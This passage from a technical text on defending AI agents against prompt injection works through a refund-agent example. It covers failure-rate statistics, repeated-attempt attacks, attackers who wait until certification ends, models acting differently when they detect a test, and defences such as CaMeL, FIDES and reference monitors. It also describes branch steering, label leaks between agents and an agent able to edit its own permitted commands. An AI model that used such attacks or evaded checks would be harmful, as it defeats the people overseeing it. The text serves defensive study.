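In an adaptive test, the attacker targets this agent and changes his approach after each failure. A successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, but a failed one may only show that the attacker was unskilled or gave up early. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on one defence, and it did no better than the fixed attacks. However, they used a small model and a single handwritten template, and they treat the result as one data point. An attacker who can use the model's internal numbers to search for effective text might do much better. The shop's test report should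 therefore state who attacked, with what access and for how long.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the refund agent makes no unapproved payment in n independent trials. If its true rate of unapproved payments is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is slightly too high for small n, giving 15% instead of 13.9% for 20 trials. One failure raises the bound by more than half:

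| Independent trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

If the shop receives 1,000 fraudulent requests a year for $400 each, it could still lose about $55,600 a year even if the agent passed all 20 trials. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

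These bounds are cases of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. After k failures in n trials, the one-sided upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. The two-sided interval uses 2.5% at each end:

Pr[at most k failures | upper end] = 0.025

Pr[at least k failures | lower end] = 0.025

For 3 failures in 100 trials, the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in 20 trials, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 trials can't prove that the agent never fails.

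Readers should check whether a published bound is one-sided, because this changes the limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports an upper limit of 16.8% on the violation rate of an AgentDojo agent that had no violations in 20 trials. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided limit for the same trials is 13.9%.

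The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, an interval calculated this way will contain it in at least 95% of repeated tests. It does not mean that a particular agent's true rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3% if these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but testers wrote them, and future attackers will write their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

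### Repeats are not new trials

The formulas assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Suppose the tester runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and sees no unapproved payment. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.30%. A deterministic agent, however, gives the same result on every repeat, so the bound for new emails is 13.9%, the same as for 20 trials.

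Most agents are somewhere in between. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how alike the results within one scenario are. With N runs in total and m per scenario, the runs are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, the shop's 1,000 runs are worth about 39, and the upper bound is 7.4%. However, a record without failures contains no information about ρ. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, count a scenario as a failure if any of its runs fails, and apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of scenarios.

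A tester who can afford 1,000 runs will estimate the average rate most precisely by running 1,000 different scenarios once each. Repeating a scenario is useful mainly for finding emails that cause a payment only occasionally.

Scenarios can depend on each other too. AgentDojo's 629 cases share 27 attacker goals, so an agent that is weak against one goal may fail many cases at once. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to plan the next attempt, so his attempts are dependent and an interval over them would be meaningless. If several attackers work separately, the tester can treat each one's whole campaign as a trial, but few companies can afford enough campaigns for a tight bound.

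Before testing starts, the tester must also choose the number of trials and the condition for passing. Someone who keeps testing until the record looks good enough will pass bad agents more often than the formula implies. If the shop changes the agent's instructions after a failure, the count starts again at zero. The new trials should include new attacks, because the change may block only the attack that succeeded.

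### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Fraudsters can try repeatedly, which raises their chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan broke through the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

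If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k:

| Attempts | Reported | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. The expected success rates are then 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, very close to the reported figures. Other mixtures could also fit these three numbers, so the match doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable. But any variation in difficulty between scenarios produces a gap in the same direction, because repeated attempts rarely succeed in the hard scenarios and add little in the easy ones, where an early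 attempt has usually succeeded already.

A single-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working in every scenario, the success rate would grow to 99.2% after a hundred attempts. If attacks always worked in 4.7% of the scenarios and never in the rest, it would stay at 4.7%. Distinguishing these cases requires many attempts per scenario, so the shop should let its test attacker try about as often as a real fraudster could. The shop can also reduce the number of attempts available to a real fraudster by limiting how often a customer may repeat a request, although a fraudster can open several accounts.

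The success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. Narisetty and colleagues say the Opus 4.5 figures come from coding tests, whereas The Decoder attributes them to a prompt injection benchmark and doesn't mention coding. The discrepancy matters because results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack it in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

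Newer models do much better. On Gray Swan's general test, The Decoder gives a success rate after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. If Opus 5's rate held for the refund agent, 500 fraudsters with 15 attempts each would obtain about ten unapproved payments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attack came directly in the chat and higher rates when it arrived through tools and outside content. The refund agent reads email through a tool, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

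### Attacks that need several steps

Some attacks work only if several steps succeed in order. An attacker might first have to get a false note into the agent's memory, then get the agent to treat the note as approval for a payment, and finally get it to make the payment. A tester can save effort by testing each step separately, with the agent set up as if the earlier steps had succeeded. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be concluded about a long series of attempts when none of these tests succeeds. The paper studies agents that try to complete dangerous tasks themselves, but the same calculation applies to an outsider who has to manipulate an agent several times.

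An attacker's chance of completing a multi-step attack depends on whether he loses his progress when a step fails. Suppose each of k steps succeeds with a small probability p, and the attacker makes B attempts, where each try at a single step counts as one. If every failure sends him back to the beginning, his chance of completing the attack is approximately Bp^k. If he keeps the steps he has completed, it is approximately (Bp)^k / k!. With four steps, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, his chance is about 1 in 10 billion if he has to start over and about 1 in 240,000 if he keeps his progress.

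Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. They calculate how many attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if progress is kept. Persistent memory could move the refund agent from the first case to the second, because a false note it has saved remains after a failed payment.

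Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps also requires that the steps don't share a hidden cause. Suppose 10% of attackers know a phrasing that fools the agent at every step, and the rest never succeed. Each step tested separately then has a success rate of 10%. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% success rate for a two-step attack, but the actual rate is 10%. The steps also have to be as hard in deployment as they were in the test, which the test doesn't measure.

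### Attackers who wait for the test to end

The shop might try the agent on live email for a month, count the unapproved payments and release the agent if there are few enough. Singh analyses what such a decision can guarantee. The tester chooses a rate q to rule out and an error probability β. The test is valid if an agent whose rate is at least q throughout the test has a probability of at most β of ever receiving the certificate.

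One rule with this property compares q with a lower reference rate p₀. After s trials with k violations, the evidence is

(s − k) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − q)) − k log(q/p₀)

The tester issues the certificate when the evidence reaches log(1/β). With p₀ = 1%, q = 5% and β = 5%, the refund agent passes after 73 clean trials, and each violation cancels the evidence from about 39 clean trials. A test with a fixed number of trials would need only 59 clean trials. The other 14 are needed because the tester can look at the results after every trial and stop at any time.

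The certificate describes the agent's behaviour during the test. If an attacker sends nothing harmful until the shop has issued it, the test results are the same as they would have been without him, and the agent passes exactly as often as an honest one would.

Singh calculates how much harm this allows. Suppose an agent that nobody attacks passes with probability at least 1 − γ and then handles H further tasks without checks. Let v be the rate of violations under attack and p the rate without one. The attacker can cause an expected number of additional violations of at least

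H (v − p)(1 − γ)

If the shop's agent passes 95% of the time, handles 1,000 further emails from fraudsters, and would make an unapproved payment in response to 20% of them, the expected number of unapproved payments is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 190.

The strictness of the test affects the formula only through the chance of passing. In one of Singh's examples, a test needs about 22,942 trials on average to rule out a rate one percentage point above a reference of 45%, and the same formula still applies afterwards. Testing alone can lower the bound only by rejecting more good agents. This problem is known from cars that met emission limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road. Singh adds a calculation of the harm and a proof that no choice of statistical test prevents it.

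The result holds only if the attacker can tell when the agent has passed, the shop can't withdraw the certificate, and the attacker still has access. All three conditions are met when a shop announces its new refund agent and stops checking it. In a laboratory test, the tester writes the attacks, so there is no fraudster hiding during the test. But as with any fixed set of attacks, a real attacker may send something the tester didn't think of.

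Singh tested the idea on AgentDojo's bank with GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. After each of 48 test periods, all of which ended in a certificate, the agent received the same four tasks with and without an attack. It broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

In another experiment, a language model played the attacker without being told when the test ended. Before each task, it received a hint that indicated a test 80% of the time during the test and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the probability that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. When the hints were coin flips, the figures were 14% and 49%. The real hints raised the number of violations after the test from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks. This increase is less certain than the others because it is no longer statistically clear if the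 missing results are filled in unfavourably.

The agent's own model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the test results are too good or too bad. The audits weren't about prompt injection, but the shop has the same reason to make its test mailbox look like the real one.

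If the shop keeps checking the agent, it can withdraw the certificate. Singh proposes a monitor that permanently stops the agent when violations accumulate too fast. Even if the attacker can watch the monitor, the number of violations above those expected at the reference rate is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of tasks. With a reference rate of 16.8% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the guaranteed limit is about 22 excess violations in 100 tasks and 260 in 10,000.

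In a live test of 48 deployments with 24 tasks each, this monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. It stopped 45 of the agents, so on average they carried out only about half of their tasks, which explains part of the improvement. The monitor also counts only violations that are discovered. If the shop never finds out that a customer lied about an approval, the resulting payment doesn't count towards an alarm. Even if the shop does find out, the payment has already gone out.

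### Calculating the probability for one context

All these methods estimate a rate from samples. For one fixed context, an engineer can instead use the model's token probabilities to calculate bounds on the probability of a forbidden output. The possible outputs form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities.

A program can follow the most probable branches and sort them. Let G be the total probability of completed outputs that obey the rule, and V the total probability of branches that have already broken it. The program hasn't explored the rest, which has probability 1 − G − V and could go either way. Therefore

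V ≤ Pr[violation] ≤ 1 − G

Exploring more branches can only bring the two limits closer together. BEAVER, a verifier from late 2025, uses this approach for rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever text follows. The rule against starting an unapproved payment is one such rule, so the program can stop following a branch as soon as it contains the payment call.

Suppose that for one fraudulent email, the program finds refusals with a total probability of 97.0% and payment calls with a total probability of 0.4%. The probability of a payment is then between 0.4% and 3.0%. These bounds are certain apart from rounding errors, whereas 100 runs without a payment would give the same upper limit with only 95% confidence. If the true probability is 0.4%, there is a 67% chance that 100 runs would contain no payments.

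The calculation requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many hosted services don't fully provide. It also works best for short outputs. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before acting spreads its probability over a huge number of possible outputs, so the unexplored share of the probability stays large and the limits stay far apart.

A bound of this kind covers only the agent's next output in one context. The bound would change if the customer had opened with another greeting, and each tool result creates a new context. The shop's rule applies to every email anybody could send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible emails of 200 tokens, and an attacker needs only one that makes payment likely. Nobody can calculate a bound for each email, so a guarantee that covers them all has to come from the way the agent is built.

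## Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

An engineer can build an agent that decides which tools to call before it reads anything an outsider wrote. The customer's email can then change the contents of a call, such as an amount or the wording of a reply, but can't add an unplanned call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, after a defence that keeps ordinary programs on permitted paths. Under the paper's definition, the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select a branch of the plan but can't add one. This holds for every possible email because it depends on what the email can affect, not on how the model reacts to it.

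### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such agents, which differ in how much the model may do once untrusted text has arrived.

**Action selector.** Like the customer-service chatbot described earlier, the model only picks from a list of predefined actions. It never receives their results, so the agent can't do tasks that require reading a result before answering, such as explaining why a parcel is late.

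In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any results, which can then only fill in arguments the plan leaves open. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attacker who plants text in the calendar can change the body of that email but can't make the agent send a second one. The agent can't do tasks that require adding calls based on earlier results.

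In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. When an agent collects invoices this way, a malicious file can at most be counted as an invoice. The pattern doesn't suit tasks that compare documents in detail, because the restricted answers contain too little information.

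Simon Willison proposed the **dual LLM** pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, and the privileged model can use a variable in a call without seeing its content. Ordinary software inserts the value when the call runs. The content of a variable therefore can't change the privileged model's plan.

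In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the privileged model writes a whole program, with conditions and loops, before any untrusted data arrives. The program can respond to results, but only in ways the model has already coded.

The **context minimization** pattern deals with untrusted text that comes from the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a discount. The chatbot turns the message into a database query, then deletes the message from its context before it writes the answer. The message can affect which offers the chatbot looks up but not how it presents them. The drawback is that answers get worse when they depend on details of the original question.

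Most of these patterns suit narrow jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications. The software engineering agent fits only the dual LLM pattern, while an email and calendar assistant could use that pattern or either of the two in which the agent writes a plan first.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system that writes the program first. It has three parts:

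- The planner is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a Python program.
- The quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text in a format that the program specifies.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

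Before a result is fetched, the planner writes the code that will process it, so the tool descriptions have to state the format of every result.

Suppose a shop employee tells the refund agent to handle the newest refund email and to pay if the department head has approved. The planner might write this program, which is simplified and invented for illustration:

```
1  email = read_newest_email()
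2  claim = extract(email, order=int, amount=float)
3  order = look_up_order(claim.order)
4  approval = look_up_approval(claim.order)
5  if approval:
6      pay_refund(order.account, claim.amount, approval)
7  else:
8      reply(email.sender, "Your refund is waiting for approval.")
```

The interpreter labels each value with the people who could have influenced it:

| Line | Value or action | Who could have influenced it |
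|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email | The customer |
| 2 | An order number and an amount | The customer |
| 3 | The order record | Shop staff, and the customer, whose order number selected the record |
| 4 | The approval record | The department head, and the customer for the same reason |
| 5 | The choice between paying and replying | The department head and the customer |
| 6 | The payment | The department head, shop staff and the customer |
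| 8 | The reply | The customer, through the address; the planner wrote the text |

Suppose the customer asks for $400 and writes that the department head has approved, but no approval is on file. Line 2 returns an order number and 400. The program takes only these two numbers from the email, so the claim about the approval is dropped. Line 4 finds no record of an approval, so line 8 sends the reply. Whatever else the email contains, it can at most make the quarantined model return the wrong numbers.

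Suppose the department head has approved $400, and the customer asks for $480. Line 5 lets this through because the planner left out a comparison of the amounts. The payment tool's policy has to catch the mistake, for instance by running `may_pay`, which rejects $480 against an approval for $400. A fixed plan alone doesn't protect the shop's money, since the planner is also a language model and can make mistakes in applying the shop's rule.

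The policy has to let the customer supply the order number and the amount if a signed, unused approval covers both. Requiring a trusted source for every argument of a payment would block even legitimate refunds, because the customer supplied the order number. The shop can still require the receiving account to come from its own record of who paid for the order. If the program had taken the account from the email, the label would show the customer as its source and the interpreter would refuse the payment. Under these rules, a customer who enters someone else's order number gains nothing, because the money goes to the person who paid for that order.

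### FIDES and the spread of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that doesn't need a complete program at the start. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but FIDES hides results from the planner if they would make its context less trusted.

Every piece of data has two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (public or secret). Data derived from several sources gets the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted. Labels can also be sets of people. If x and y are two pieces of data and xy is anything made from both, then

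writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, Ann and the support staff may read Ann's order, and Ben and the support staff may read Ben's. Only the support staff may then read a summary of both orders, so FIDES would stop the refund agent from sending that summary to Ann. This enforces the shop's rule against revealing other customers' orders, and no one has to examine the text of the reply.

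FIDES spreads labels through a run as follows:

1. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts influenced it.
2. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads.
3. Anything the tool writes to storage gets that label too.

Under these rules alone, an ordinary agent would lose the authority to make payments as soon as it read its first email, as in Biba's model. FIDES avoids this by checking each field of a result. If a field has a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, and FIDES fills in the content together with its label. A policy can therefore require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to be trusted, while allowing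 untrusted text in the message.

When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no. FIDES adds the form to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, too few to hold an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues did not test this restriction because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

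### What LLMbda proves

CaMeL came without a proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give such a proof for LLMbda, their programming language for agents, in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. An LLMbda program can start a separate conversation with a model, clear a conversation, and run code a model has written. Every value and conversation has a label.

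The main theorem is a form of noninterference in which untrusted input can affect only whether a program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during the run, and assumes nothing about what the model writes. The theorem holds for model-written code because that code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If the conversation contained an untrusted email, everything the code computes is untrusted too.

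To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues compare two runs with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted inputs. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each trusted result in the two runs.

1. They define an artificial way of running programs that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes untrusted and puts an empty value in its place.
2. Skipping can only make a program more likely to finish, so each trusted result is at least as probable as in the real run.
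3. The artificial run never uses the untrusted inputs, so it gives the same probabilities ω in both cases.
4. Therefore μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every trusted result, and the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1.

If both real programs always finish, the probabilities in μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so both equal ω and therefore each other. Any difference between them can only come from runs that don't finish. The same argument works for secrets, with "secret" in place of "untrusted".

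Real agents sometimes have to treat untrusted data as trusted, and LLMbda requires the program to do this explicitly, with the command `endorse`. For example, an agent might endorse the category that a quarantined model has assigned to an email. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't cause a secret to leak, however often a program does it. A third shows that the interpreter produces results with the probabilities given by the mathematical definition, so the first two theorems also apply to the software that calls the model. Lean has checked all the proofs.

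Several parts of a real refund agent would still lie outside the proof:

- The code that contacts the model over the network is unverified, and the third theorem assumes that the model's answers follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation.
- The theory treats tools and data sources as parts of the program, which a real mailbox or payment service is not.
- A developer has to label each source correctly and put a check in front of each sensitive tool.
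- Nothing stops a careless planner from endorsing an email that it should have kept untrusted.

The theorems also don't show that the agent does its job.

### Usefulness and cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

FIDES's task completion fell further in its own tests, which used the older model GPT-4o. Across AgentDojo's four environments, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of the tasks without any policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. No attack that violated the policies succeeded. Costa and colleagues say most of FIDES's failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. With the stronger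 reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent that they wrote in LLMbda. Each agent attempted 16 tasks three times with GPT-5.2 and no attacks:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) |
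| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Randori, policies on | 36 of 48 (75%) |

With only 16 different tasks, these rates are uncertain by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points either way. The drop when CaMeL's policies are turned on is still large, and it was similar with a second model. Banking is probably an unfavourable case for CaMeL because, by Costa and colleagues' count, the right calls depend on what the agent reads in 44% of banking tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks.

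Randori did better because its planner may endorse data. In tests with three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were on a task in which the agent had to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to endorse data, the agent resisted this attack too, but it completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks on the two models they retested.

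The same experiment shows how much of the protection comes from the fixed plan and how much from the policies. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 needed a tool call that a program for the task would normally never contain. Only the other 47 tested the policies. But a fixed plan can be too general to protect anything. When a task told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out any tool call the file named. With the policies off, an attack from those 97 combinations then succeeded.

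CaMeL lowers task completion less with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested it on industrial maintenance tasks that an agent divides among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the need for another call became clear only after the program had started. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program carried on because the plan didn't provide for this.

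*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this weakness. It reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Each of the new benchmark's 60 tasks requires the agent to replan and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models tested, and no attack on it succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks succeeded.

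CaMeL scored zero partly because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan handles badly and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. Missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its own tests on this benchmark because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each environment. It also finds that, of the 60 tasks, the user's request leaves an action open in 12, only a parameter open in 30 and nothing open in 18. A program written in advance can often look up a missing parameter, so a version of CaMeL with suitable policies might complete some of these tasks. Still, the results make it hard to recommend CaMeL for open-ended work, where an agent keeps discovering what it has to do next.

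### False values and wrong branches

The quarantined model can be deceived as easily as any other. If an agent summarises a customer's complaint for the department head, text in the complaint can make the summary misleading, and a person then acts on it. CaMeL's design goals exclude harms that consist only of text, as well as the case of the false bill, where the user has told the agent to obey the document. Garby and colleagues note that the few attacks that still counted as successes against CaMeL, FIDES and two other recent systems were of these kinds. They suggest that tracking where data came from can't stop such attacks, because somebody would have to judge whether the content is true.

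An attacker can also use a false value to select which branch of the plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans have to include branches for the different things the screen might show. An attacker who controls part of a web page can add a fake button that leads the agent into a dangerous branch. Control-flow integrity is intact because the agent still follows its plan.

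The department head's record controls the branch at line 5 of the refund program. Suppose the planner had instead written the program to ask the quarantined model whether the email mentions an approval, and to pay if the answer is yes. FIDES's rule about restricted answers might accept this because the answer is a single bit, but the customer could still produce a yes by falsely claiming approval in the email. Limiting the size of an answer protects against injected instructions but not against false claims. The policy on the payment tool would still block the payment, because it checks the approval record itself.

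*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations. If a condition can only be established from untrusted content, the planner asks the user before it commits to the plan. This limits the damage a wrong branch can do, but the user has to answer more questions.

### Side channels and lost labels

An outsider may be able to infer a secret from what the agent does, even if no message contains it. Suppose the shop keeps a secret list of customers under investigation for fraud, and the agent emails a courier only about customers who are not on it. The emails contain nothing secret, but the courier can work out who is on the list. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that secret data has no effect on public data along any given sequence of actions, but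 the choice of sequence may still depend on a secret. They argue that full noninterference, which would rule out that dependence too, would practically forbid an agent from writing anything public once it has read a secret. They also point out that web browsers make the same compromise.

CaMeL does track such choices, but Garby and colleagues found that when a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter marks the variable as secret only if that branch runs. For example, a flag might start as "clear" and change to "flagged" if the customer is on a secret list. For a customer who isn't on the list, the branch doesn't run and the flag stays public, so anyone who reads it can learn that the customer isn't on the list. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda avoids it in conversations by stopping any program that would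 add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

They found another leak in how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planner for a new one, in a loop that runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and many attempts can reveal the whole secret. Randori instead lets the planner practise on made-up data until its program works, and only then runs the program on the real data. CaMeL's interpreter can also lose a label, because inserting an untrusted value into text makes the result count as trusted. This flaw is more worrying for integrity, since a policy can't act on a missing label.

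CaMeL's designers had demonstrated two other side channels and called formal verification a crucial next step. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their extension has the same gap in tracking, but it doesn't leak through repeated attempts because it doesn't retry failed programs. How much these leaks matter depends on the agent. The shop mainly worries about wrong payments, and learning a secret one bit at a time doesn't help a fraudster who needs a signed approval.

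### Passing work to another agent

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL without any policies. An attacker had planted text in the database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner read the whole message as its user's instruction. The planner then wrote a program that also sent the applicants' data to the attacker, even though no agent had departed from its plan.

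Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even when each agent has control-flow integrity on its own. The proof assumes only that an agent can use the result of one call in the next. Their remedy splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result.

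They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the divided messages. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test shows little about what a skilled attacker could do to the strongest models, and the proof is better evidence for the remedy than the zero success rate.

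### When the next step depends on the email

Many useful requests, such as adding any meeting requests in an inbox to the calendar, require an agent to act on what it reads. Proposed defences handle this differently. CaMeL can prompt the user to approve a call that its policy would otherwise block. FIDES lets the planner learn a restricted answer, and Randori lets the planner endorse particular data before the run begins. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would give the agent a narrower job. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defences, because users who have to approve many calls stop reading them, and an attacker can try to deceive the user too.

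Sometimes the shop can avoid the problem by changing the order of the work. Dongol proves that if a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, then the agent leaks nothing that the same plan wouldn't leak with a model that ignores injections. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker can't observe timing. The revocation must come first because an agent that reads the email before giving up its tools could obey the email in between.

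This can work for refunds, even though the agent currently reads the customer's email before paying, because the payment doesn't need anything from the email. The agent could start with the approval records, pay each refund that has a valid, unused approval to the account that paid for the order, and give up the payment tool before opening the mailbox to answer customers. No email could then change a payment in that run, so the payments would satisfy noninterference without any labels on the emails. Customers could still influence future payments by persuading the department head to approve a refund, as the shop intends. A personal assistant rarely has this option, because its user's wishes aren't stored as signed records.

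## Checking each action before it takes effect

Even when an agent has to read text from outsiders before it acts, a program outside the model can check each action just before it runs, without knowing why the model chose it. The check can fail if its rule is flawed, if the records the rule relies on are wrong, or if the agent can move money without going through the program.

### The reference monitor

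In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presented a plan from a panel of experts, who assumed that a malicious user could run any program on the machine. The plan relies on a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

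- nobody can tamper with it;
- it checks every access;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's examples of failure include GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system therefore became part of the security mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Anderson also doubted the value of teams that test a system by attacking it, because failing to find a flaw doesn't show that the system is secure.

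The natural place for an agent's reference monitor is between the model and its tools, where it acts as a gate. Amp, the programming agent that could edit its own list of permitted commands, failed the requirement that the monitor be protected from tampering. A gate that checks only calls to outside services misses any access the agent makes through built-in tools. A language model makes a poor gate because nobody can analyse its answers to every possible input.

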